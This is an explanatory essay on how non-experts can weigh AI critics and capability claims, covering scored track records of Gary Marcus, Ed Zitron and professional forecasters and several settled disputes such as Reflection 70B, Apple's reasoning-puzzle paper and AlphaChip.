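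The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier concluded from a large body of research that people are less gullible than many suppose. People check messages against what they already believe and notice whether a source has been right before. When they are too tired or confused to evaluate a message, they tend to become more stubborn. If Mercier is right, a non-expert who can't follow a critic is more likely to keep believing the company, or whatever else they already believed, than to fall for the criticism.

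People with partial knowledge can judge a critic by checking the claims they are able to verify, a method Goldman rules out for complete novices. Suppose a programmer can check three of the many factual statements in a critic's article, and that a careful critic gets 95% of such statements right while a careless one gets 60%. A careful critic would get all three right 86% of the time and a careless one 22% of the time, so three correct statements raise the odds that the critic is careful by a factor of about four. One error among the three lowers the odds by a factor of about three. Starting from even odds, the programmer would be 80% sure that the critic is careful in the first case and 24% sure in the second.

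The programmer has to check the statements, though, not just whether they match her opinions. Grundmann warns that agreement with a layperson's beliefs is no evidence of reliability if those beliefs are wrong. Overconfidence makes this worse because it leads people to give too much weight to what they already think. Someone who knows a little programming could reject a correct criticism because it uses a term loosely.

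Critics have some responsibility for this too. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo describe the dilemma of an expert who can send only one message to a mixed audience. A detailed message loses people who can't follow it, while a simplified one can put off those who notice what it leaves out. A critic who writes that a model "just memorised the answers" will reach many more people than one who explains which test questions resembled which training examples. But an informed reader may then find a question the model couldn't have memorised and reject the critic's whole argument, when only the simplified version is wrong. A longer version, if there is one, is a better basis for judging the argument.

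The statements a reader can check may be the ones the critic took most care over, or the easiest to get right, so passing three checks is weaker evidence for the rest of the article than the calculation suggests. People with different skills can reduce this problem by dividing the work. If a programmer runs the code, a statistician looks at the sample size and a lawyer reads the terms of the company's test agreement, they are much more likely to find a mistake than one reader alone, and none of them needs to be an expert on AI.

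## The scored records of prominent AI skeptics and forecasters

A past record is the only sign on Goldman's list that someone else can score for a non-expert. In 2026 people scored the records of two of the best-known AI skeptics, Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron, a columnist whom many readers treat as an authority on the finances of AI companies. Researchers have also scored experts and professional forecasters on the same years of progress, so readers can compare them with the skeptics.

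### Scoring a record

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. It depends heavily on who does the counting. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86%, but the programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), puts it at 7% for the same predictions. The hit rate also depends on how daring the predictions are, since someone who predicts every year that no meteorite will destroy a city has a perfect record.

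A hit rate also ignores how confident the person was. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right, so about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely should happen. The Brier score, which the Metaculus analysis used, penalises poor calibration, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% ten times and is right seven times averages 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. If she had said 70% every time, she would have averaged 0.21.

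Easy predictions can distort this measure too. If someone makes ten predictions with complete confidence and all of them fail, their average score is 1, the worst possible. Adding ninety equally confident predictions that could hardly fail, such as that a company will either find funding or run out of money, lowers the average to 0.1.

A reader needs about 33 scored claims to be confident, at odds of 20 to 1, that a critic is right 80% of the time rather than 60%. This assumes the two rates are equally likely at the start. Each correct claim is 1.33 times as probable from the better kind of critic (0.8/0.6), and each wrong claim is half as probable (0.2/0.4). If the critic is the better kind, the odds in his favour therefore grow by about 9.6% per claim on average. Luck still matters after 33 claims, since 27 correct claims give odds of 37 to 1 and 26 give only 14 to 1.

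Very poor records take fewer claims to detect. About nine are enough, on average, to distinguish a source that is right 20% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. The claims have to be separate, so a critic who forecasts the same crash in 33 newsletters has made only one prediction.

Long, accurate records can still mislead people if everybody relies on them. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist predicted the result of a toss, then tossed the coin once, and could see the others' average Brier scores. Some interpreted their tosses more carefully than others. When they judged one another but formed their own beliefs alone, the scientists with the best reputations soon tended to be the most accurate. When they also moved their beliefs towards those of the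 top scorers, the community became less accurate, and a good reputation became a much weaker sign of being right.

After a few tosses, some people have excellent scores by luck, and others copy them. Soon everyone believes nearly the same thing, and the scores no longer distinguish good judges from bad ones. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, it would take about 3,000 tosses to tell someone who believes 70% from someone who believes 72%, at the same 20-to-1 standard.

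In Huang's model, waiting for 50 coin tosses before trusting anyone's record greatly improved accuracy. Having half the scientists choose at random whom to listen to helped a little. Huang notes that an earlier model, in which people learn slowly whom to trust, gave much more optimistic results. Her coin tossers all answer the same question and never pick their topics, so 50 is not a rule for judging AI commentators. The result is still discouraging, because few commentators have made close to 50 dated predictions, and several became famous for one or two early ones.

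### Gary Marcus's 2,218 claims

In March 2026 a GitHub user published the Marcus AI Claims Dataset. According to *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026), the dataset covers the 474 posts Gary Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and scores 2,218 testable claims from them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026.

AI models scored the claims. Claude judged all 2,218, and ChatGPT worked separately as a cross-check, sorting the material into 164 themes and comparing it with AI companies' documents. A final step reconciled the two sets of verdicts.

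Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that evidence could settle, and he did best when he pointed to a specific technical flaw. The two models disagreed about borderline cases but agreed about the clearest groups of claims, such as those on security holes and an AI bubble. A reader on the forum Hacker News said that Marcus is mainly known for predicting a crash, and that the dataset counts this prediction as wrong.

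The same discussion, copied on the site's frontpage, raised serious doubts about the method, including that no human had verified the verdicts. One reader objected that a company's documents were unlikely to confirm criticism of the company. The dataset's creator replied that only the ChatGPT cross-check relied on them. The main scores came from Claude's judgment, without a published table of evidence. This answers the objection but leaves readers with even less to check. The creator also conceded that using language models to score claims about language models is circular, and had no clean answer except that anyone could spot-check the data. Another reader asked why strangers should do work that the creator hadn't done.

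Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because different chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, as Spiro found with forecasts. Both models also come from companies that Marcus criticises, though it isn't clear which way that would push the scores. Checking just 100 randomly chosen verdicts by hand would show how often the models scored correctly, to within about ten percentage points.

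The hit rate would still be hard to interpret. With 2,218 claims, luck is not a concern, even if many of them repeat one another. But claims that models make things up, or that somebody has tricked one into leaking data, describe the present and were nearly certain to be true. One commenter compared Marcus to a preacher who links undisputed facts to an untestable prophecy. Suppose a critic correctly writes 95 times that a model has made a mistake, and wrongly writes five times that the industry is about to collapse. His hit rate is 95%, but a reader deciding whether to sell shares should look at the five predictions of collapse. Another commenter suggested scoring chains of claims, so that a true premise earns less credit when it supports a false conclusion. That would produce a better dataset but be much harder to do.

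Marcus's defenders also fairly pointed out that some of the claims marked against him had no deadline and might still come true.

Marcus does not seem to have published a reply to the dataset, but he does grade his own predictions. Marcus (2025) judged that his seven predictions about GPT-4, made in December 2022, had largely held for every model released in 2024, with one still pending. He then made 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by confidence. With high confidence, he predicted that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year. He also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, chose for a bet about 2027. Scorers need dates and levels of confidence, and many of his opponents supply neither.

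Marcus's record on AI's present abilities is more mixed. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, accused him of denying abilities that AI already had. One commenter thought the attack was counterproductive because Marcus had been willing to admit mistakes when people pointed them out politely.

### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Zitron has called AI a bubble since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described his work on AI finances as "must-reads, even for his critics" when it released the podcast *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025). Luu thinks people cite Zitron so that they can say somebody has looked at the numbers.

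Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He left out predictions that ChatGPT had misread and ones that were unfalsifiable or nearly tautological. One Reddit user had mocked Zitron for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but Luu found that Zitron had predicted it would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was true, but Luu left it out because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options.

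He judged Zitron "wrong on roughly everything" that remained. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta a dying company. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline.

Luu reads language like this as near-total certainty, at least 99.9999% in some cases. That is harsh on a writer who routinely exaggerates. But even if the remark about Gemini meant only 90% confidence, a well-calibrated forecaster would get three such predictions in a row wrong only one time in a thousand.

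Readers can spot some of Zitron's errors without financial training. Zitron estimated that Anthropic had earned $3.6 billion in 2025, and thought this showed that something was wrong with the company's own figures. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet behind the estimate and found that it skipped 1–10 February, counted 1–10 March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. After Lee corrected the dates, the discrepancy went away.

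The audit has limits, some of which Luu points out. He expects it to contain mistakes, because a long run of bad arguments makes a reader careless. He has already corrected his reading of one prediction, which he took to be about GPT-5 but was probably about GPT-4.5. He would prefer several people to score the predictions independently. ChatGPT's list of predictions isn't a random sample and may lean towards the most quotable claims. For an earlier audit of futurists, Luu took his subjects from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them himself. But he picked Zitron after seeing a screenshot of a post that mocked Zitron's record, so the result can't show how skeptics in general have done.

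The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing Zitron's 2024 articles with his recent ones. In 2024 he quoted companies that said AI had made no difference to their revenue, which was good evidence at the time. He also wrote that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing" and wasn't getting much more efficient. By April 2026, a model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much to use. Zitron's conclusion stayed the same, but his main argument became that AI companies were lying about their revenue.

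Zitron also argued both that the companies were building too many data centres and that they weren't building the ones they had announced. If the second claim were true, the first would be less of a problem, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about data centres. The Argument still takes the possibility of a bubble seriously, since OpenAI and Anthropic could bankrupt each other even if they report all their revenue honestly. If that happens, Zitron will have been right about something important, though Luu adds that a crash would not make him right about what the models can do.

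Zitron has not answered the audit in any detail. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* reports that when Vanity Fair asked him one question about his mistakes since 2024, he brushed it off by saying he had learned a lot in those two years. The failed predictions Luu found run to November 2025, however. Most of the later ones he found could not be tested or had not come due. By then Zitron had decided that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", which will spare him some misses but also means that nobody can score him. When a radio programme asked how he could be certain that a collapse was coming, he replied, "I feel it in my soul", according to a WIRED profile excerpted by Longreads (2025).

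### Experts and professional forecasters

Forecasters, like the skeptics, underestimated AI. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Four of those concerned AI: scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The institute's follow-up post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

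| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A typical one of the four results favours the experts by a little under 3 to 1. That is a more sensible estimate of what the tournament showed about the two groups than the figure of about 65 to 1 from multiplying the four results together, because all four questions are largely about how fast the same kind of model would improve, which makes them closer to one question than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical.

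Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. Accuracy on these questions also had no clear connection with how dangerous a person thought AI or other threats would be by 2100. On this evidence, an excellent record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore little reason to trust a critic more about catastrophe.

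The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked his own forecasts of benchmark scores against those of several groups after two years, and Astral Codex Ten quotes his ranking. Metaculus did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt, and both were well calibrated. Experts in a forecasting tournament came next, then the tournament's superforecasters. Forecasters on the site Hypermind came last after badly underestimating progress on MMLU.

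Later panels were still too cautious about mathematics. In a survey of 277 experts from August to September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution about a year later. A 60% forecast of something that happens earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect the error in timing. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, 60% is about 6% a year, and the experts probably thought the early years less likely than the later ones.

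Medians also don't show how much panellists disagree. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median benchmark forecasts were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of hard programming problems by 2030.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. The State of AI Report (2026) brought the total to 69 graded predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 67% if partial hits count as hits. The editors grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for every verdict and never edit the original wording. They deliberately predict unusual events, so their 48% may reflect more skill than a much higher rate on safe claims. They have done best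 on what companies would build and sell, and worst on investment and geopolitics.

By its own account, the State of AI Report's misses were also mostly about timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an open part of the US–China trade war within a year. It scored this as a miss, although chips were at the centre of the dispute by 2022. Zitron's fans defend him as "just early", but the report would count that as wrong.

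Public bets avoid many arguments over grading because both sides agree on the terms beforehand, but they tend to be few. Yudkowsky gave an AI at least twice the chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025 that Christiano did, so the result favours his view by at least 2 to 1, though he also thought a gold unlikely. A reader would need many more such bets before preferring one man's judgment to the other's.

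### Errors in both directions

Skeptics, superforecasters and most experts underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics and knowledge. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

People who run or build AI systems have often erred the other way. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known predictions. By mid-August it had settled five, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold was a hit. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are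 far too few to rate anyone, and the ledger is anonymous and favors the most publicized ones. Still, Marcus had publicly disputed Musk's forecast and was right.

These errors fit a pattern of fast progress in the laboratory and slow change outside it fairly well. Measured abilities arrived sooner than most forecasters expected, while the replacement of human workers came later than the companies' leaders had promised. Revenue is an exception, because it grew faster than expected. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care.

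In mid-August, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked ten predictions she had made about which tasks AI would complete by the end of 2026. She had given five easier tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones 20%, so she should have expected AI to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. With over four months left, it had completed about three of the easier ones, and it was arguable whether it had completed one of the harder ones, a publishable mathematics paper. She thinks milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and jobs such as organising a wedding still far off. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, but explains where she overruled them.

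Raising every forecast of AI progress to correct for past underestimates would have been reasonable in 2022, but doing the same to newer forecasts may overshoot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the nine months before spring 2026, both groups had already raised their expectations of AI's impact.

### Particular products and general trends

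Skeptics seem to have done better at judging particular products than at predicting where the technology was heading. The Marcus dataset suggests this, if its scoring can be trusted, and so does an older exchange between Marcus and Scott Alexander. Alexander had looked at Marcus's lists of things that GPT models got wrong and noted that later versions fixed most of them. His post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's reply, in which Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right but denied that this addressed the underlying problem.

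Both could be right. Each of Marcus's lists accurately described the model he was criticizing, and a reader deciding whether to rely on that model should have believed him. Alexander was asking how long the flaws would last, and some have lasted a while. After OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, Marcus predicted that its trouble with physics wouldn't go away, and at the start of 2025 he could still say it hadn't.

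Skeptics do better on products partly because the task is easy. Every model has faults, and a critic can try a hundred questions and publish the worst answer. Someone forecasting the next model can't select results this way. Skeptics can still get products wrong, and several of Zitron's worst misses concerned particular products and companies. He was more reliable in 2024, when he was reporting what businesses had said about their own use of AI.

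## Disputes over AI capability claims and how they ended

A critic's record covers many claims, but a non-expert usually has to judge a single dispute, often within days of hearing about it. Several disputes about what AI systems could do are now old enough that we can tell who was right and what an outsider could have known at the time.

### GPT-4 and the MIT coursework

In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could earn a perfect score on MIT coursework. Its fifteen authors, several of them MIT professors, collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams required for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering or computer science. The older GPT-3.5 solved a third of them. After the researchers refined their prompts, GPT-4 solved every question in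 a test set that excluded questions with images. GPT-4 also graded the answers.

The paper appeared on Thursday 15 June, and more than 500 people shared the news on Twitter within a day. Three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, came across it on Friday morning. They doubted the method within an hour and the questions within two. Zhang and colleagues had used few-shot prompting, which means showing the model some solved questions before asking it a new one. According to iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked*, the students thought this had let ChatGPT cheat its way through MIT. In a good part of the data, GPT-4 was like a student "fed the answers to a test right before taking it".

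The students put their code online with a grading spreadsheet that anyone could comment on, and volunteers with PhD-level knowledge helped mark the answers. Of the first 96 questions marked, GPT-4 got about 58% right and 32% wrong, and the rest were invalid questions or mostly correct answers. GPT-4 had to answer these questions without any solved examples, so the 58% isn't a corrected version of the perfect score, but it gives an idea of how much the prompts and the automatic marking had added.

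On 24 June, nine days after the affair began, three professors among the co-authors issued a public statement, and another author, Iddo Drori, withdrew the paper. Drori said he withdrew it because the team lacked permission to release the data, so anyone who read only the official notice would not have learned that the score was unsound.

A year and a half later, *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, found that systems like GPT-4 could answer up to 85% of university assessment questions correctly. The students had been right to dispute the perfect score, but anyone who took their critique to mean that GPT-4 was hopeless at coursework would have been badly wrong.

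### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small company that makes AI writing software, announced "the world's top open-source model". He had adapted Meta's free Llama 3.1 70B model and said his version could notice and correct its own mistakes. VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024) repeated the scores he reported. VentureBeat later explained, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduces, that it had neither the time nor the resources to run tests and that most companies had been honest so far. Its article was therefore not independent evidence for Shumer's claims.

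Shumer had released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so other people could run it, but they could not reproduce his results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Reflection did worse than the Llama model it was based on, according to The Decoder (2024). Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the files, and he gave a few testers private access to a version that he said worked better. Everyone else had to rely on those testers to judge that version. Five days after the launch, Shumer apologised and wrote, "I got ahead of myself", IBM reported.

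The fuller explanation took almost a month. Sahil Chaudhary, whose start-up Glaive had supplied the training data and had Shumer as an investor, published a post-mortem that blamed a bug in the scoring code. The score on the MATH benchmark fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and the score on a set of school-level word problems fell from 99.2% to 95.2%. Two other scores fell by two or three points, and two rose slightly. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) also quotes Yuchen Jin, who had hosted the model at first and then turned against it. Jin noticed that Chaudhary had claimed to reproduce all but two of the scores, while his own figures showed that at least four had changed.

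Some critics had gone further and accused Shumer of fraud. They suspected that the privately hosted version was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude, because it sometimes described itself as Claude. Chaudhary denied this and released the weights, the training data and the code. A Reddit user pointed out that he'd had a month to train a new model that also described itself as Claude, so the release could no longer settle the question. The narrower criticism, that the scores did not reproduce, held up within days. Nobody has proved the fraud accusation, and a non-expert had much less reason to believe it, even though many of the same people made both claims.

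### A study of a thousand materials scientists

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool introduced in a large American company's materials laboratory. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study* (2025), the paper credited the tool with 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more new products. Two leading labour economists praised it. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". The Wall Street Journal, the Atlantic and Nature covered it, and a top economics journal asked for a revised version.

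Outsiders could not rerun the analysis in this case because the company was anonymous and its data were private. In January 2025 a computer scientist raised questions about the work, according to *Controversial AI paper withdrawn after MIT investigation*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, describes someone with a background in computational materials science taking doubts to Acemoglu, who took them to MIT. The university began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May, six months after the paper came out, it announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and Acemoglu and Autor used the same words in a joint statement (MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025)).

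MIT has not published its reviewers' findings because privacy law protects students. Non-experts therefore have to take the verdict on trust, as they did the paper, but the verdict is much better evidence. The reviewers could demand answers from the author, and two famous economists and their university had good reason to want the paper to be sound.

On the day of the announcement, a blogger trained in materials science called the paper fraudulent and listed its warning signs (The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*). The company supposedly had 1,018 researchers working on materials discovery, but the blogger could think of only four American firms that might, and none fitted well. The paper used a single scale for how much a new material resembled known ones, across metal alloys, polymers and everything else, which makes little sense to a specialist. Every result was also suspiciously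 clean. The blogger admits to having had the benefit of hindsight, and hadn't opened the paper when it first made the news because the result sounded so reasonable.

Robert Palgrave, a frequent critic of claims about AI and new materials, had been skeptical from the start, mainly because it is hard to define when a material is new. Acemoglu and Autor, who praised the paper, were excellent judges of whether the statistics suited the question, but people like Palgrave were better placed to judge whether a laboratory could produce such measurements. An economist who commented on the blog post could have raised an alarm without knowing any chemistry. This reader remembered thinking, on first skimming the paper, that the company had too many researchers and that the work was too much for one author.

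### Apple's puzzles

In the next dispute, the critics' own work came under attack. In June 2025 a team at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles that they could make larger step by step, because the questions in ordinary mathematics tests may be in the training data.

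One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move it to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 disks need 255. Another puzzle was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

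In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, the models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving them the solution procedure made no difference. The researchers thought that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal reported the result, and Marcus judged it "basically correct" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

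The most widely shared reply to Apple's paper was Lawsen's (2025) *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a satire written mostly by Claude. In *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen's reaction when a researcher told him that real conference submissions are often about as good: "That's when I realised I'd messed up." Marcus emphasized that the reply was a joke and contained mathematical mistakes. But Kellogg noticed that it also contained real objections, which can be judged whether or not Lawsen was serious.

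Lawsen's best point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot get across, yet Apple's team had counted failures on those puzzles against the models. Lawsen was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes in a revised version of the paper. They added that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

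Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles, and the model got as many as 100 pairs across. This was only a partial reversal, because the large puzzles used a boat for four, which makes the crossing much easier. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

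The other popular objection was that the models failed because long solutions exceeded the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model can write. Lawsen's first version calculated that this would happen at seven or eight disks, almost exactly where the models failed. It assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, and readers pointed out that models don't do this. At about 10 tokens a move, 8 disks take 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens available, and even 12 disks take about 41,000. Lawsen corrected the calculation, which moved the limit to 12 or 13 disks, and argued instead that the models had chosen to stop early.

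Apple's data don't fit the space-saving explanation well either. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, which saving space wouldn't explain. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, so output length could hardly matter, and Gemini still had trouble at around eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), another team gave models 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks. None of the answers was cut off, so the token limit wasn't the main cause of the failures.

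Lawsen had also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he admits he ran too few trials to prove much. Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher, made a more serious version of this argument. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that chatbots come with tools such as a code interpreter, so he saw little reason to judge the language model without them. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a teacher who sets integrals by hand wants to see whether the student understands, even though software could supply the answers. Chan's argument is more relevant to a business that wants a puzzle solved, while Apple's results are more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a language model can reliably follow a long procedure on its own.

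The broad conclusion about barriers has held up less well than the measurements. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025, describes a system of language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, had several copies vote until one answer led by a fixed number of votes, and discarded responses that showed signs of trouble.

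A small calculation suggests why this works. In Apple's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, 18.2% of the time. A model that gets each move right 99.3% of the time would do about the same, since 0.9933 to the power of 255 is roughly 0.18. It would solve ten disks only about once in a thousand attempts, so accuracy can collapse even though the model is no worse at any single move. If copies of this model voted on each move until one answer led by four, the chance of a wrong move would drop to about 1 in 480 million, even in the worst case where all the wrong copies choose the same move. They would then solve the million-move puzzle 99.8% of the time. As with human endorsers, this depends on the copies making their mistakes independently.

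Steady small errors can't fully explain the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10. The million-step system also differs from the single model in Apple's tests. Apple's team were largely right about the models they tested, but their finding was a poor guide to what people would soon build. The following month, two laboratories' models reached gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad.

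### Google's chip layouts

A dispute over Google's claims about an AI system for designing computer chips has gone unresolved for more than three years. Chip designers have to decide where to place a chip's large blocks, such as memory, which affects how much wiring the chip needs and how well it runs. In 2020 Google researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to place the blocks through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In a 2021 paper in Nature they wrote that it matched or beat human designers. They also said it saved thousands of hours of work on each generation of Google's own AI chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

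In 2023, a team led by Andrew Kahng, a specialist in chip design, tried to reproduce the method and reported disappointing results. The same year, Igor Markov, a former professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) that it lagged behind human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly the improvements. He also complained that the Nature paper had withheld most of the inputs that others would need to reproduce it. He pointed to a public contest in 2023 in which no reinforcement-learning method came in the top five, and to a whistleblower inside Google (Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*). Nature added an editor's note and opened an investigation, and an outside expert who had reviewed the paper retracted the commentary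 he had written for the journal. Nature did not retract the paper, and in September 2024 it published an addendum by the authors.

The Google team's main answer was that Kahng's team had tested AlphaChip without pre-training, the step in which it is supposed to practise on many chip blocks before it meets a new one. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, compared this to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game, and noted that the word "pre-train" appeared 37 times in their Nature paper. Kahng's team had said that Google's public code did not support pre-training. The Google researchers replied in the same paper that pre-training only means running the program on several examples, which anyone could do. In an earlier statement, which Communications of the ACM reported in 2023, they objected that the critics had compared their 2020 method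 with software that didn't exist in 2020.

The point about pre-training is a good one, because a learning system that hasn't practised will do worse. The failed reproduction is therefore weaker evidence about the published method than it first seemed. But the pre-training point doesn't answer Markov's complaint about the missing inputs, which he repeated in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. The obvious remedy would have been for Google to publish results on public test designs. "People cannot say the claims are wrong," Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM, but he thought Google could have chosen to provide that evidence.

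Google kept using the system. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that it has taken over more of the layout with each new generation of the company's AI chips. This is evidence that the system is useful, since engineers have little reason to keep a tool that spoils expensive chips. It can't show that the system beats the alternatives, because outsiders don't know what the same engineers would have produced without it.

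In 2026, the dispute over Google's AlphaChip still lacked its central comparison, a head-to-head test. In May, Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)* reported that no such test was available because the data were proprietary, and that neither Google's internal studies nor outside replications had shown the claimed benefits. Google's researchers dispute that last finding. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, an April 2026 paper by specialists, credited AlphaChip with being the first to treat placement as a reinforcement learning problem but noted that it learns inefficiently. The title suggests that the specialists thought expert-level results were still to come.

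Members of the AlphaChip team founded Ricursive, a company that investors valued at $4 billion (Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026)). The valuation reflects what investors hope the team will do next, so it's hardly evidence about a comparison from 2021. On 18 November OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first chip. AI can therefore help design better chips, but that doesn't mean AlphaChip beat the best existing methods five years earlier. A non-expert can safely believe that Google uses AlphaChip and that AI now improves chips, while remaining undecided about the Nature paper.

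### Two accurate reports on AI mathematics

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI a test called First Proof. It consisted of ten lemmas, small theorems a professor might give a good graduate student, and the mathematicians kept their own proofs secret for about a week. The publicly available models they tried produced confident proofs of all ten, of which two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. Howlett (2026) concluded in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that artificial intelligence was "not about to replace mathematicians".

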